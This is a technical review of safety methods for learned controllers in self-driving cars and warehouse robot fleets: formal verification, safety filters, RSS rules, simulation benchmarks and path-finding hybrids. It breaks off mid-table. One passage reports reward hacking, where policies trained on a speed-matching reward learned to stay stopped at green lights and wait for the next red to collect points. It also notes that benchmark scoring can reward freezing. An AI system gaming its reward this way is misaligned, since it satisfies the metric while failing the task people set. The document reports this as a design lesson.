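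Verifiers also contain bugs. The competition recorded one wrong answer from the winning tool and 955 from another, whose author blamed a late programming error. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, gave none. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 and found violations in 16. The next two tools each found 17 violations, so their results differ from the winner's on at least one query. Rounding is probably the reason, because the organisers accept violations that miss the limit by up to 0.0001. Engineers can guard against that by proving a slightly stricter requirement than they need. Bugs are a bigger worry, and Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

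For small networks, verification eases the conflict between retraining and demonstrating safety. A retrained network needs a new proof, but getting one may take minutes, whereas a fleet would have to drive for months. Verification helps much less with interpretability, because a proof that the network will never do a certain thing doesn't explain how it chooses among the things it may do.

### Overriding the network

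The other approach is to assume that the network may do anything, and to limit the damage. Suppose a car is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can reliably slow it at *b* = 4 m/s². It needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 50 metres to stop.

The Simplex architecture pairs an unproven controller with a simple backup, here full braking. A written rule hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. If the rule runs every tenth of a second, it must allow for the learned controller accelerating as hard as possible, say at 2 m/s², until the next check. The car would cover 2.0 metres in that time, reach 20.2 m/s and need another 51.0 metres to stop, so the backup must take over once the lorry is less than 53 metres away. Until then the learned controller can issue any command. One of the original papers, cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive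 Safety* (2022), presented the architecture as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running.

Braking hard at the last moment is safe but unpleasant. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every action to satisfy

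d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant (they allow more general functions too). Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Near it, *h* may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there. At each moment the filter picks the action closest to the learned controller's choice that satisfies the condition. If the choice already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

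One way to construct *h* is to ask how much room would be left if the backup manoeuvre began now. With the lorry at distance *D*, that is *h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*). The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at the chosen acceleration *a*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*, and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

If *γ* = 0.5 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 90 metres to go, *h* is 40 and the filter forbids any acceleration. At the same speed, the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 70 metres and the full 4 m/s² at 50 metres.

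Some plausible choices of *h* do not work. For cruise control on small wheeled robots, Ames and colleagues used *h* = *D* − *τv*, which keeps the vehicle at least *τ* seconds behind whatever is in front. With *τ* = 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a stationary lorry, is on the edge of this safe region. To stay inside, it would have to brake at 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Building *h* from a manoeuvre the car can perform avoids this problem.

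### The following distance

The lorry was stationary, but most vehicles ahead are moving and may brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, on behalf of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The minimum gap behind another car is

*d* = *vr* + ½*Ar*² + (*v* + *Ar*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

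or zero if this is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *r* is the rear car's response time, *A* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms are the distance covered before the rear car responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. With *w* = 0 and *r* = 0.1 seconds the formula gives the 53 metres calculated for the lorry.

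Now let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *r* = 0.5 seconds, *A* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more once its response time is up.

Anyone can read this rule, dispute the value of *B*, and check whether a given car obeyed it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the reasoning formally by expressing the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proving that it prevents collisions between cars following one another in a lane. It also derived monitors from the proved model that report when a simulated car departs from it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes a larger ambition for RSS, that no accidents would happen if every car followed the rules. It also points out that the rules draw a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and that where the line falls depends on what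 a society accepts.

### What the rule costs

Most of the 40 metres comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear one. If both can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is only 12.8 metres. The larger gap is right for the worst case, but that case is rare, and in dense traffic other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap, forcing the car to drop back each time. Regulators could choose a smaller *B* to get smoother traffic, but the guarantee would then fail when somebody brakes harder than *B*.

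The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the true gap is 38 metres but the sensors measure it as 42. The measured gap satisfies the rule, so the filter does nothing. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the gap is 2.4 metres too short and the rear car hits the front one at about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). Engineers can add a margin for measurement error, but this makes the car more cautious. No margin helps if the perception system misses the car in front, because then there is no distance to put into the formula. Similarly, the guarantees of warehouse path-finding algorithms assume that the robots' actual positions match those recorded in the software.

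Engineers can retrain the learned network without redoing the proof, which doesn't depend on the network's parameters. But the filter itself doesn't adapt. On snow *b* might be 2 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s would double to 100 metres, so a filter set for dry roads would be unsafe. Setting it for snow would make the vehicle needlessly slow on dry roads. Estimating the grip while driving would solve this, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate being accurate.

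### A closed lane

A filter works well for stopping distances because they can be calculated from physics, but physics has no formula for recognising a closed lane. If two cones stand 4 metres apart across the entrance to a closed lane, a car 2 metres wide can drive between them with a metre to spare on each side. A barrier function that requires half a metre of clearance would stay positive throughout, and a rule about following distance would not apply if the lane beyond were empty, so the filter would let the car in.

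A stricter rule could treat the gap between two cones as a wall. That would keep this car out, but roadworks also use cones to mark the two sides of an open lane, and those may well be 4 metres apart too. The car could therefore measure the same pair of distances whether the gap is closed or open. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from the rest of the scene, such as the signs, the line formed by the other cones, or perhaps a worker waving.

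Verifying the network directly is difficult for the same reason. The requirements for ACAS Xu are inequalities about distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a comparable formula for which camera images show a closed lane. Engineers can still check whether small changes to a particular photograph of a closure would change the network's answer, and the traffic-sign results suggest that they often would.

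The practical solution is to train a separate detector to mark closed areas, and have the filter keep the car out of them. This is an improvement because the detector's output is readable and engineers can test it on recorded images without driving. But they have proved only that the car stays out of the areas the detector marks. How often the detector misses a closure is again a statistical question. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 varied closures without a miss. That is feasible, but it covers only one hazard.

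### Learning after approval

If a network keeps changing its parameters in service, the evidence about the network itself is out of date after the first change.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has mostly worked on machine learning models whose training ends before approval. NASA slides from 2021 describe EASA's first guidelines as aimed at supervised, off-line learning, in which engineers train the model on labelled examples beforehand and then freeze it. EASA published its current proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal extends to unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to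 particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says that the agency sought comments from both unmanned and manned aviation. So far the framework covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and a delivery drone that flies itself seems to be more autonomous than either.

In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", and for configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use. In practice, configuration control favours a frozen model, because a network that changed its own parameters in flight would leave its approved configuration with every update. The requirement doesn't in itself ban learning in flight.

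Freezing a network's parameters prevents the controller from learning during operation. If a drone's rotor wears in a way that training didn't cover, engineers have to retrain the model and assemble new evidence. A frozen controller can still adapt explicitly or implicitly, but implicit adaptation is harder to verify because a proof has to cover every state that the network's memory can reach.

A safety filter's guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, so freezing the network is arguably unnecessary for hazards that the filter can express, such as flying too close to a building. The filter doesn't help when someone has closed a landing site with a strip of tape. The drone then relies on the network to notice the tape, and a network that has kept learning could have become worse at this since it was last tested.

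## Driving experiments in simulation

Proofs and safety filters rule out some actions, but they do not show how well a controller drives with the rest. Researchers mostly test this in simulation, where they can run a hand-written planner and a learned one in the same scene with the same traffic. In many of these tests, the planner receives a list of objects and a map instead of camera images, so the results compare planning but not perception.

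### Hand-written rules on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark draws 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator supplies a detailed map and the true position and speed of every nearby object. In non-reactive mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula that is more than twenty years old. Each scene's score, out of 100, is a weighted average of progress, comfort, time to collision and compliance with the speed limit. This average is multiplied by penalties that usually reduce the score to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

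Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, let the same formula drive the test car. The car follows the centre of its lane and accelerates at

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²].

On an empty road, the acceleration is close to *a* until the speed *v* nears the target *v*₀, and the exponent *δ* sets how abruptly it then falls. Once the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead has shrunk to the safety margin *s*\*, the last term cancels the acceleration and the car starts to slow down. The formula scored 77 in reactive traffic, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72.

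Their own planner, PDM-Closed, tries 15 variants of the formula, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions in the lane. It assumes that everyone else keeps the same speed and direction, simulates each variant for four seconds, scores the results for rule-following, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If the best variant would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed scored 92. An engineer can look up why it rejected each of the other 14 variants.

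The 2023 nuPlan challenge also included an open-loop score for predicting what the human driver did, and PDM-Closed scored only 42 on it. So the team added a learned network that adjusts the plan beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's steering controller does not use that part of the plan, so the network doubled the open-loop score to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version of this combination beat 24 other entries. The highest open-loop score, 86, came from a network that received no information about other road users, but that network scored only 54 when it drove the car.

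PDM-Closed had help that a real car would lack. Its perception was perfect, and its internal scoring closely resembled the benchmark's. Other planners have since overtaken it, as the scores collected by Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, show:

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes, replayed traffic | Ordinary scenes, reactive traffic | Hard scenes, reactive traffic |
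|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best planner on nuPlan | Written | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | not given |

The mixed planner has the best score in every column. PDM-Closed handles the hard scenes badly, so PDM-Closed's score on them is a poor indication of how written rules perform in general.

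Score gaps of a point or two between the top planners probably mean little. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 ordinary scenes on which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, such as a car that began the scene off the road, and in eight more the simulated traffic behaved in an unrealistically dangerous way. The test is also short. By the rule of three, a planner that completed all 1,118 ordinary scenes without a crash could still crash once in 373 scenes, or about once every 93 minutes.

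### Rare situations

Hallgarten and colleagues thought nuPlan was too easy, because the planner PDM-Closed scored almost perfectly even though it could not change lanes. They built a harder benchmark, interPlan, by adding cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, or moving the destination so that the car had to change lanes. It has 80 scenes, ten of each type, and none of the planners had trained on them.

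PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on ordinary scenes to 42 on unusual ones. The learned planners all scored lower, with GameFormer dropping from 75 to 11 and DTPP from 73 to 25. In construction zones, PDM-Closed scored 18 and plain IDM scored 0. At accident sites, every existing planner except DTPP scored 0. Crashed cars rarely appear in recordings, and PDM-Closed stopped behind them even though they would never move.

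The rule-based planners did better than the learned ones, even though they did not cope with the new situations. In the 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed scored 62 despite never reaching the right lane, and it had no collisions. Another rule-based planner, with an extra rule for changing lanes, reached the right lane 52% of the time but avoided collisions in only 80% of the scenes. Both planners used readable rules and no learning, yet there was still a trade-off between safety and progress.

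The best result came from a planner that combined a language model with PDM-Closed. Once a second, the language model chose one of five manoeuvres, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, and PDM-Closed carried it out. With a small Llama model, this planner scored 53, while models that wrote out the path themselves scored between 16 and 22. The language models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between the two designs is large. The combined planner still got stuck behind obstacles because it kept switching between overtaking and waiting.

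In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the hand-written planner PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its options score zero, and then a learned policy takes over. An engineer can therefore see which one was driving, but not why the learned policy acted as it did. The learned policy also tends to overfit to the traffic it trained against, which is a problem because it takes over only in unusual situations.

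### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning avoids the compounding errors of imitation, but someone has to design the reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied a popular reward that gives points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects points continuously. Some policies learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

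Jaeger and colleagues replaced this with

reward = (share of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − (final penalty).

The soft penalties for faults such as speeding are factors between 0 and 1. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. Since there is only one route to complete, waiting at a green light earns no reward.

Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million simulated steps, along with larger batches, raised CaRL's score in CARLA from 31 to 64. An imitation planner scored 62, and the best earlier reinforcement learner scored 22. The hand-written PDM-Lite scored higher, at 73, and had half CaRL's rate of collisions with vehicles (0.18 against 0.36). But PDM-Lite receives advance information about which staged event is coming, which no real car could have, and CaRL drove 31% faster. CaRL's main failures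 were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by other cars in scenes where a car runs a red light. Jaeger and colleagues trained and tested it in the same towns, so the results don't show how well it would drive on unfamiliar maps. Anyone can read the reward and the overhead picture of the road that the network receives, but how the network turns that picture into steering is opaque.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Apple on driving on unfamiliar maps. The team built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Up to 150 of these agents share a map and head for random destinations. Each has randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights, and none can observe the others' weights. The network drove 1.6 billion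 km in under ten days on one eight-processor machine, and never trained on human driving.

The team then tested the planner, without further training, on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. It beat the previous best score on all three. It had been trained on distorted versions of eight synthetic maps, while nuPlan and Waymax use real streets, some with traffic on the left. This is strong evidence that a learned planner can handle new road layouts without retraining.

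The policy's failure rate depends on which collisions are counted as its fault. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or one in 236. The team reviewed them and judged the policy at fault in five, or one in about 8,800 scenes. Many of the others look unavoidable, for example because the scene began with a pedestrian already touching the car. In nuPlan the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the team attributed all of them to faulty scenes or to other road users. In Gigaflow itself the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents, but the same network also controlled the other traffic.

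*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with other software, with the eventual goal of driving on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance, but their training differed in several ways, so this was not a strict replication. Gigaflow's inputs are another obstacle. Its network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with some noise added, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that on-board sensors can hardly supply such a description. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to image inputs.

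Engineers can set the vehicle type and driving style directly, and can change an input to see how the output responds. This gives them some control over the policy, but it remains hard to interpret.

### More data and larger models

Waymo scaled up imitation in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, including construction zones and road closures. The models use five seconds of history to predict how eight road users, one of which can be the Waymo car, will move over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced the error by about the same proportion. The best model size grew as computing to the power 0.63, or about 4.3 times for each tenfold increase. For the same amount of training computing,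 the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

Closed-loop driving improved along with prediction, whereas Dauner and colleagues' best predictor drove badly. The results probably differ because Dauner and colleagues compared different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues compared one design at different sizes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) still reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for diffusion-based planners. Prediction error may therefore be useful for deciding how large to make a model but misleading for choosing between designs. It is also an average, so it can fall while a model keeps failing at rare events such as road closures.

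Design matters as well as size. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) tests design choices in closed loop and finds complementary benefits from generating plans by diffusion and from predicting the path separately from the speed along it. The paper reports that the resulting camera-only model, BevAD, achieves the best results on Bench2Drive, a CARLA test that penalises collisions, stalling and unfinished routes. Separating path from speed, as hand-written planners have long done, also makes the output a little easier to interpret, because an engineer can tell whether the car chose a bad path or took a good one too fast.

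### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The NAVSIM benchmark tests planners that start from real sensor data. It presents a recorded moment, takes the planner's path for the next four seconds, and calculates where the car would go while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. Its current score, the extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS), descends from the scoring inside PDM-Closed and has nine components:

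| Component | Effect on the score | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplies by 0, ½ or 1 | The car does not cause a crash; hitting a stationary object gives ½ |
| Drivable area | Multiplies by 0 or 1 | The car stays on the road |
| Driving direction | Multiplies by 0, ½ or 1 | The car keeps out of oncoming lanes |
| Traffic lights | Multiplies by 0 or 1 | The car does not run a red light |
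| Progress (*P*) | Weight 5 | Distance covered, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely cover |
| Time to collision (*T*) | Weight 5 | The car is not about to hit something |
| Lane keeping (*L*) | Weight 2 | The car stays near the middle of its lane |
| History comfort (*H*) | Weight 2 | The plan continues the car's previous motion smoothly |
| Extended comfort (*E*) | Weight 2 | Successive plans agree with each other |

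The score is

(product of the four multipliers) × (5*P* + 5*T* + 2*L* + 2*H* + 2*E*)/16.

The benchmark waives a component if the human driver broke the same rule in the recording.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn across traffic and the next gap may be too short. If the car waits, it makes no progress but gets full marks for everything else, so it scores 11/16, or 0.69. If it goes, it scores 1 for getting across cleanly and 0 for hitting another car. With a collision probability of *q*, going has an expected score of 1 − *q*, so a planner that maximises expected score will go whenever the risk of a crash is below 31%. If the car could instead creep forward and earn 60% of the progress points, it would score 0.875, and going would raise its expected score only if the risk of a crash were below 12.5%.

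Because the score multiplies its components, a car that crashes also loses its points for progress, which it would keep if the components were added. Any extra speed that adds risk therefore puts the whole score at stake, and a planner can protect its score by driving cautiously. Guan and colleagues note that a policy which over-optimises short-term collision avoidance may freeze or crawl. Safety and progress also conflict on real roads, but in the benchmark the weights determine how much risk a gain in progress is worth, and no regulator would accept a 31% chance of a crash to save four seconds.

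Replayed traffic does not show how other drivers would have responded. A merge may count as a collision although a real driver would have made room, or pass as safe because the recorded driver slowed down for another reason. The planner also commits to a single four-second path, so its errors have little time to compound. NAVSIM's second version partly addresses this by restarting the planner from synthetic views near where its first plan might have taken it.

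Simulating other drivers' reactions also causes problems. When Dauner and colleagues replayed human drivers' recorded paths in nuPlan, the paths scored 94 when the surrounding traffic was replayed too, but only 80 when it was simulated to react. The drivers had responded to the real traffic around them, and the simulated traffic moved differently.

### One network or readable modules

Hawke and colleagues argued for end-to-end learning in 2021. They objected that modular systems lose information between modules and need more hand-written rules as a company adds cities and unusual situations. With a single network, they argued, its makers can improve it everywhere by adding data.

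The main argument for modular systems is that their faults are easier to find and fix. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, observe that end-to-end models lack the interfaces where engineers used to test each part, so debugging becomes a costly cycle of collecting data and retraining, guided by guesswork. Their own remedy is to change features inside NAVSIM planners. Ilievski and colleagues add that a network is harder to verify when it predicts other road users only implicitly. They also concede that separate modules can work against each other, for instance when one picks a manoeuvre that the next cannot carry out safely.

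Most of the results above don't bear directly on this dispute. In PDM-Closed, CaRL, Gigaflow and Waymo's scaling study, the planner works from a readable description of the scene. These results are evidence about whether to learn the planner, and a modular system can have a learned planner. Gigaflow and the scaling study support learning it, and the nuPlan table supports learning it and then checking its output with rules.

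Look's main experiment comes closer. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, produces readable intermediate outputs, including detected vehicles, forecasts of their movements and a map of the drivable road. Look froze the model and replaced only its planner with sixteen textbook planners, which received only those outputs. The tests used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and inserts extra cars.

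UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best scored 41.8. That planner searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed while checking the plan against the forecasts. It hit a standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. Look had not tuned the textbook planners on HUGSIM.

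Swapping the planner also helps locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay in the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remains unknown because Look did not repeat the runs with the true positions of the cars. The swap would be impossible with a network that has no readable outputs.

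Other results from the same experiment support Hawke and colleagues. The textbook planner left the route more often in turns because UniAD's road map often omitted the branch the car was supposed to take. A learned planner can also use the network's internal features, which may contain what the map omits. When another car steered straight at the test car, the forecasts were wrong and the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. On the same 436 scenarios, a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9, ahead of all sixteen textbook planners.

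## Experiments with warehouse fleets and picking arms

The software that directs a fleet of warehouse robots usually has the position and destination of every robot, and there are no human drivers to avoid. Perception errors, which complicate many driving tests, matter much less here. The main difficulty is routing hundreds of robots past each other. Some hand-written methods are proven to find a solution whenever one exists. Learned policies have no such proof, but the best recent results on crowded floors come from combining them with hand-written methods.

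### Two robots in a corridor

Multi-agent path finding usually treats the floor as a grid. At each time step a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots may not occupy the same cell or swap cells. A solution brings every robot to its goal, and a good one does so in few moves.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a bay beside cell 3 where one robot can wait. Robot A is in cell 2 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B is in cell 3 and has to reach cell 1.

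PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking) plans one step at a time. It ranks each robot's possible moves by how close they bring the robot to its goal, and the robot with the highest priority moves first. Suppose A has the highest priority. Its best move is into cell 3, so B has to leave and temporarily inherits A's priority. B can't enter cell 2, because the two robots would swap places, so it can only move to cell 4 or the bay, which are equally far from its goal. If PIBT picks the bay, A drives past and both robots arrive after seven moves in total. If it picks cell 4, A pushes B along until B is in cell 5, at the end of the corridor. B then has nowhere to go, so PIBT backtracks and leaves A in cell 4, and both robots stand still as long as A has priority.

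LaCAM (lazy constraints addition search) gets them out. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) explains that LaCAM records every arrangement of robots it has tried and uses PIBT to propose the next one. If PIBT proposes an arrangement already recorded, LaCAM forces a different one by fixing where one robot goes, then two, and so on. In the corridor, it will sooner or later try backing A into the bay, which lets B pass. Its first solution may contain pointless moves, but a later version, LaCAM*, keeps improving the solution and eventually finds the best one.

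LaCAM is complete, meaning that it finds a solution if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Two robots on six cells have only 30 possible arrangements, so the search ends almost at once. With 100 robots and up to five moves each, a single arrangement can have as many as 5¹⁰⁰ successors, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. LaCAM is therefore guaranteed to give an answer eventually, but not within the seconds available in a warehouse.

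### Policies with a local view

A learned policy can skip the search by running the same network once for each robot to pick its next move from its surroundings. Jain and colleagues trained one such policy, MAGAT+, to imitate LaCAM3, a fast version of LaCAM. Each robot receives an 11 × 11 patch of the grid and messages from robots up to seven cells away. MAGAT+ takes at most 5 milliseconds to choose the next moves for 128 robots. If a robot is late, the policy acts on the new situation, whereas a search method may have to replan for the whole fleet.

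A policy that always picks its top-ranked move can cause deadlock. It does the same thing whenever the surroundings are the same, so two robots can step back and forth in front of each other indefinitely. Picking moves at random, in proportion to the policy's preferences, breaks the loop but also produces bad moves. The policy may also send two robots into one cell, so researchers often run its choices through PIBT before the robots move. This prevents collisions on the grid but doesn't guarantee that the robots will reach their destinations.

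He, Duhan and colleagues (2026) come closest to matching search with a policy of this kind in *PRIMAL3*. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on groups of 8 to 14 robots. Later in training, LaCAM3 supplied a robot's move whenever the policy's output did not clearly favour one. In operation, the system runs without LaCAM3, using only the policy and a modified PIBT.

On 200 problems per fleet size, set on 32 × 32 maps with randomly placed obstacles, PRIMAL3 solved all of them with 50 robots, 95% with 200 robots and 92% with 300. LNS2, a search method that starts with colliding paths and repairs them a few robots at a time, solved every problem at all three fleet sizes. PRIMAL3 did worse on mazes, solving 93.5% of the problems with 64 robots and about half with 128. LNS2 and LaCAM3 solved nearly all the maze problems with 64 robots.

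The search methods had 30 seconds of computing time to produce a complete plan, while the learned policies had 512 steps to bring every robot to its goal. Exceeding either limit counted as a failure. Because the limits were different, a warehouse operator can't use these success rates to determine which approach would do better with the same computer and the same deadline.

They also count a problem as failed if a single robot fails to arrive. In the mazes with 128 robots, nearly all the robots did. If each of *N* robots independently gets stuck with probability *ε*, the chance that all of them arrive is

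(1 − *ε*)^*N* ≈ exp(−*εN*),

which falls quickly as the fleet grows. He and colleagues tested this on larger maps. The best earlier learned policy, HMAGAT, solved 83.5% of problems with 1,000 robots and 25% with 10,000, which roughly fits one stuck robot in 6,800. PRIMAL3 still solved 95% with 10,000 robots, which corresponds to about one in 195,000. Real jams trap several robots together, so these are descriptive figures rather than true failure rates per robot.

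PRIMAL3 also completed one run with 100,000 robots. This shows that it can be done, but one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The large maps were also less crowded, with robots on a quarter of the free cells, compared with roughly 40% in the hardest test on random maps. At these sizes, He and colleagues compared PRIMAL3 only with HMAGAT, so the results don't show how search would have performed.

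Engineers gave PRIMAL3's network seven numbers per robot that people can understand, such as how many bottlenecks lie on its route and whether its goal is in a dead end. In a version that already lacked expert guidance and communication between robots, removing these numbers cut the success rate in mazes from 48% to 23.5%. The readable inputs therefore improved reliability in this test, but how the network turns them into moves is as opaque as before. The inputs also require a map of the floor, which warehouses have but which would be missing for a robot in an unknown building.

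### Letting a network guide the search

Attempts to combine learned policies with search had mostly produced poor results. Jain and colleagues quote a 2024 paper that found all learned methods worse than plain LaCAM. Their hybrid, LaGAT, does better on crowded floors. It keeps LaCAM and PIBT but replaces PIBT's ranking of moves by distance with the ranking from MAGAT+, which can account for nearby robots. In the corridor, a good network would rank the bay above cell 4.

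The network is still wrong sometimes, so LaGAT includes a hand-written check. If a robot that hasn't reached its goal returns to a cell it occupied a step or two earlier, with the same robots next to it as before, LaGAT discards the network's ranking for that robot and goes back to ranking by distance.

Jain and colleagues gave LaGAT and LaCAM3 30 seconds each on small, crowded maps, including a warehouse with up to 128 robots. Both solved nearly all the problems, though on a map with densely scattered obstacles and the most robots, LaGAT solved 30 of 32 and LaCAM3 solved 24. LaGAT took longer to find its first solution, but that solution was considerably shorter, and its routes were still shorter after both methods had spent the remaining time improving them. A method's success rate on one type of map is a poor guide to its success on another. LNS2, which had solved every problem on He and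 colleagues' random maps, solved none in the crowded warehouse with 128 robots.

LaGAT's advantage mostly disappeared on large, open maps. LaCAM3's first solutions were already close to the best possible and slightly better than LaGAT's, and the final results were about equal. A warehouse with wide aisles and few robots would gain little from the network.

Engineers adapt LaGAT to a new building by retraining its network. After about 100 hours of general training, they generate 1,000 problems on the building's map, solve them with LaCAM3, and train the network on the solutions for another four to eight hours. Without this retraining, the success rate drops. The network also works at robot densities where LaCAM3 runs out of time. LaCAM3 finds good routes quickly when there are fewer robots, and Jain and colleagues think the network learns rules from those routes that still work when there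 are more.

### Why the guarantee survives

LaGAT is complete even though nobody has proved anything about its network, because LaCAM's completeness doesn't depend on how PIBT ranks the moves. The ranking determines which arrangement the search tries first, and the forced moves eventually cover all the others. A useless network would slow the search, perhaps greatly, but the search would still eventually find a solution if one exists.

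The written check needs an extra step in the proof. Each time LaGAT overrides the network for a robot, it discards its record of the forced moves already tried from that arrangement and starts again. Endless restarts would break the guarantee, but each override is permanent for that robot in that arrangement, so 100 robots can cause at most 100 restarts per arrangement.

As with a safety filter, engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, so adapting it does not reduce the system's proved reliability. Retraining can still change how often LaGAT finishes within 30 seconds, which only testing can measure.

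### A hybrid with no guarantee to keep

Some search methods are not complete to begin with. Prioritised planning orders the robots and plans their full paths one at a time, each avoiding the paths already planned. For example, robots A and B could start in cells 2 and 4 of the same corridor, each with the other's cell as its goal. If A plans first, it drives straight to cell 4 and stays there, which traps B in cell 5. If B plans first, it traps A in cell 1. Both orders fail, although the robots could pass each other if one used the bay.

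Prioritised planning, which plans robots' paths one at a time in a set order, is popular because it is fast. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the warehouse-robot company Symbotic, trained a network to choose the order. They studied the continuous version of the problem, in which a robot gets a new task as soon as it finishes the last. Every five steps, the network proposes five orders, the planner works out paths for each, and the system uses the best one. If some robots still have no valid path, a hand-written rule makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide, which can leave them stuck.

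The tests used two simulated floors. One resembled an Amazon warehouse, with obstacles on 15% of the cells, and the other resembled a Symbotic warehouse, with obstacles on 57%. Each method had one second of computing time per planning step. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 steps.

| Method | Amazon-style, 80 robots | Amazon-style, 120 robots | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | Symbotic-style, 120 robots |
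|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBT | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Priority-based search | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| WPPL, winner of a 2023 competition | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
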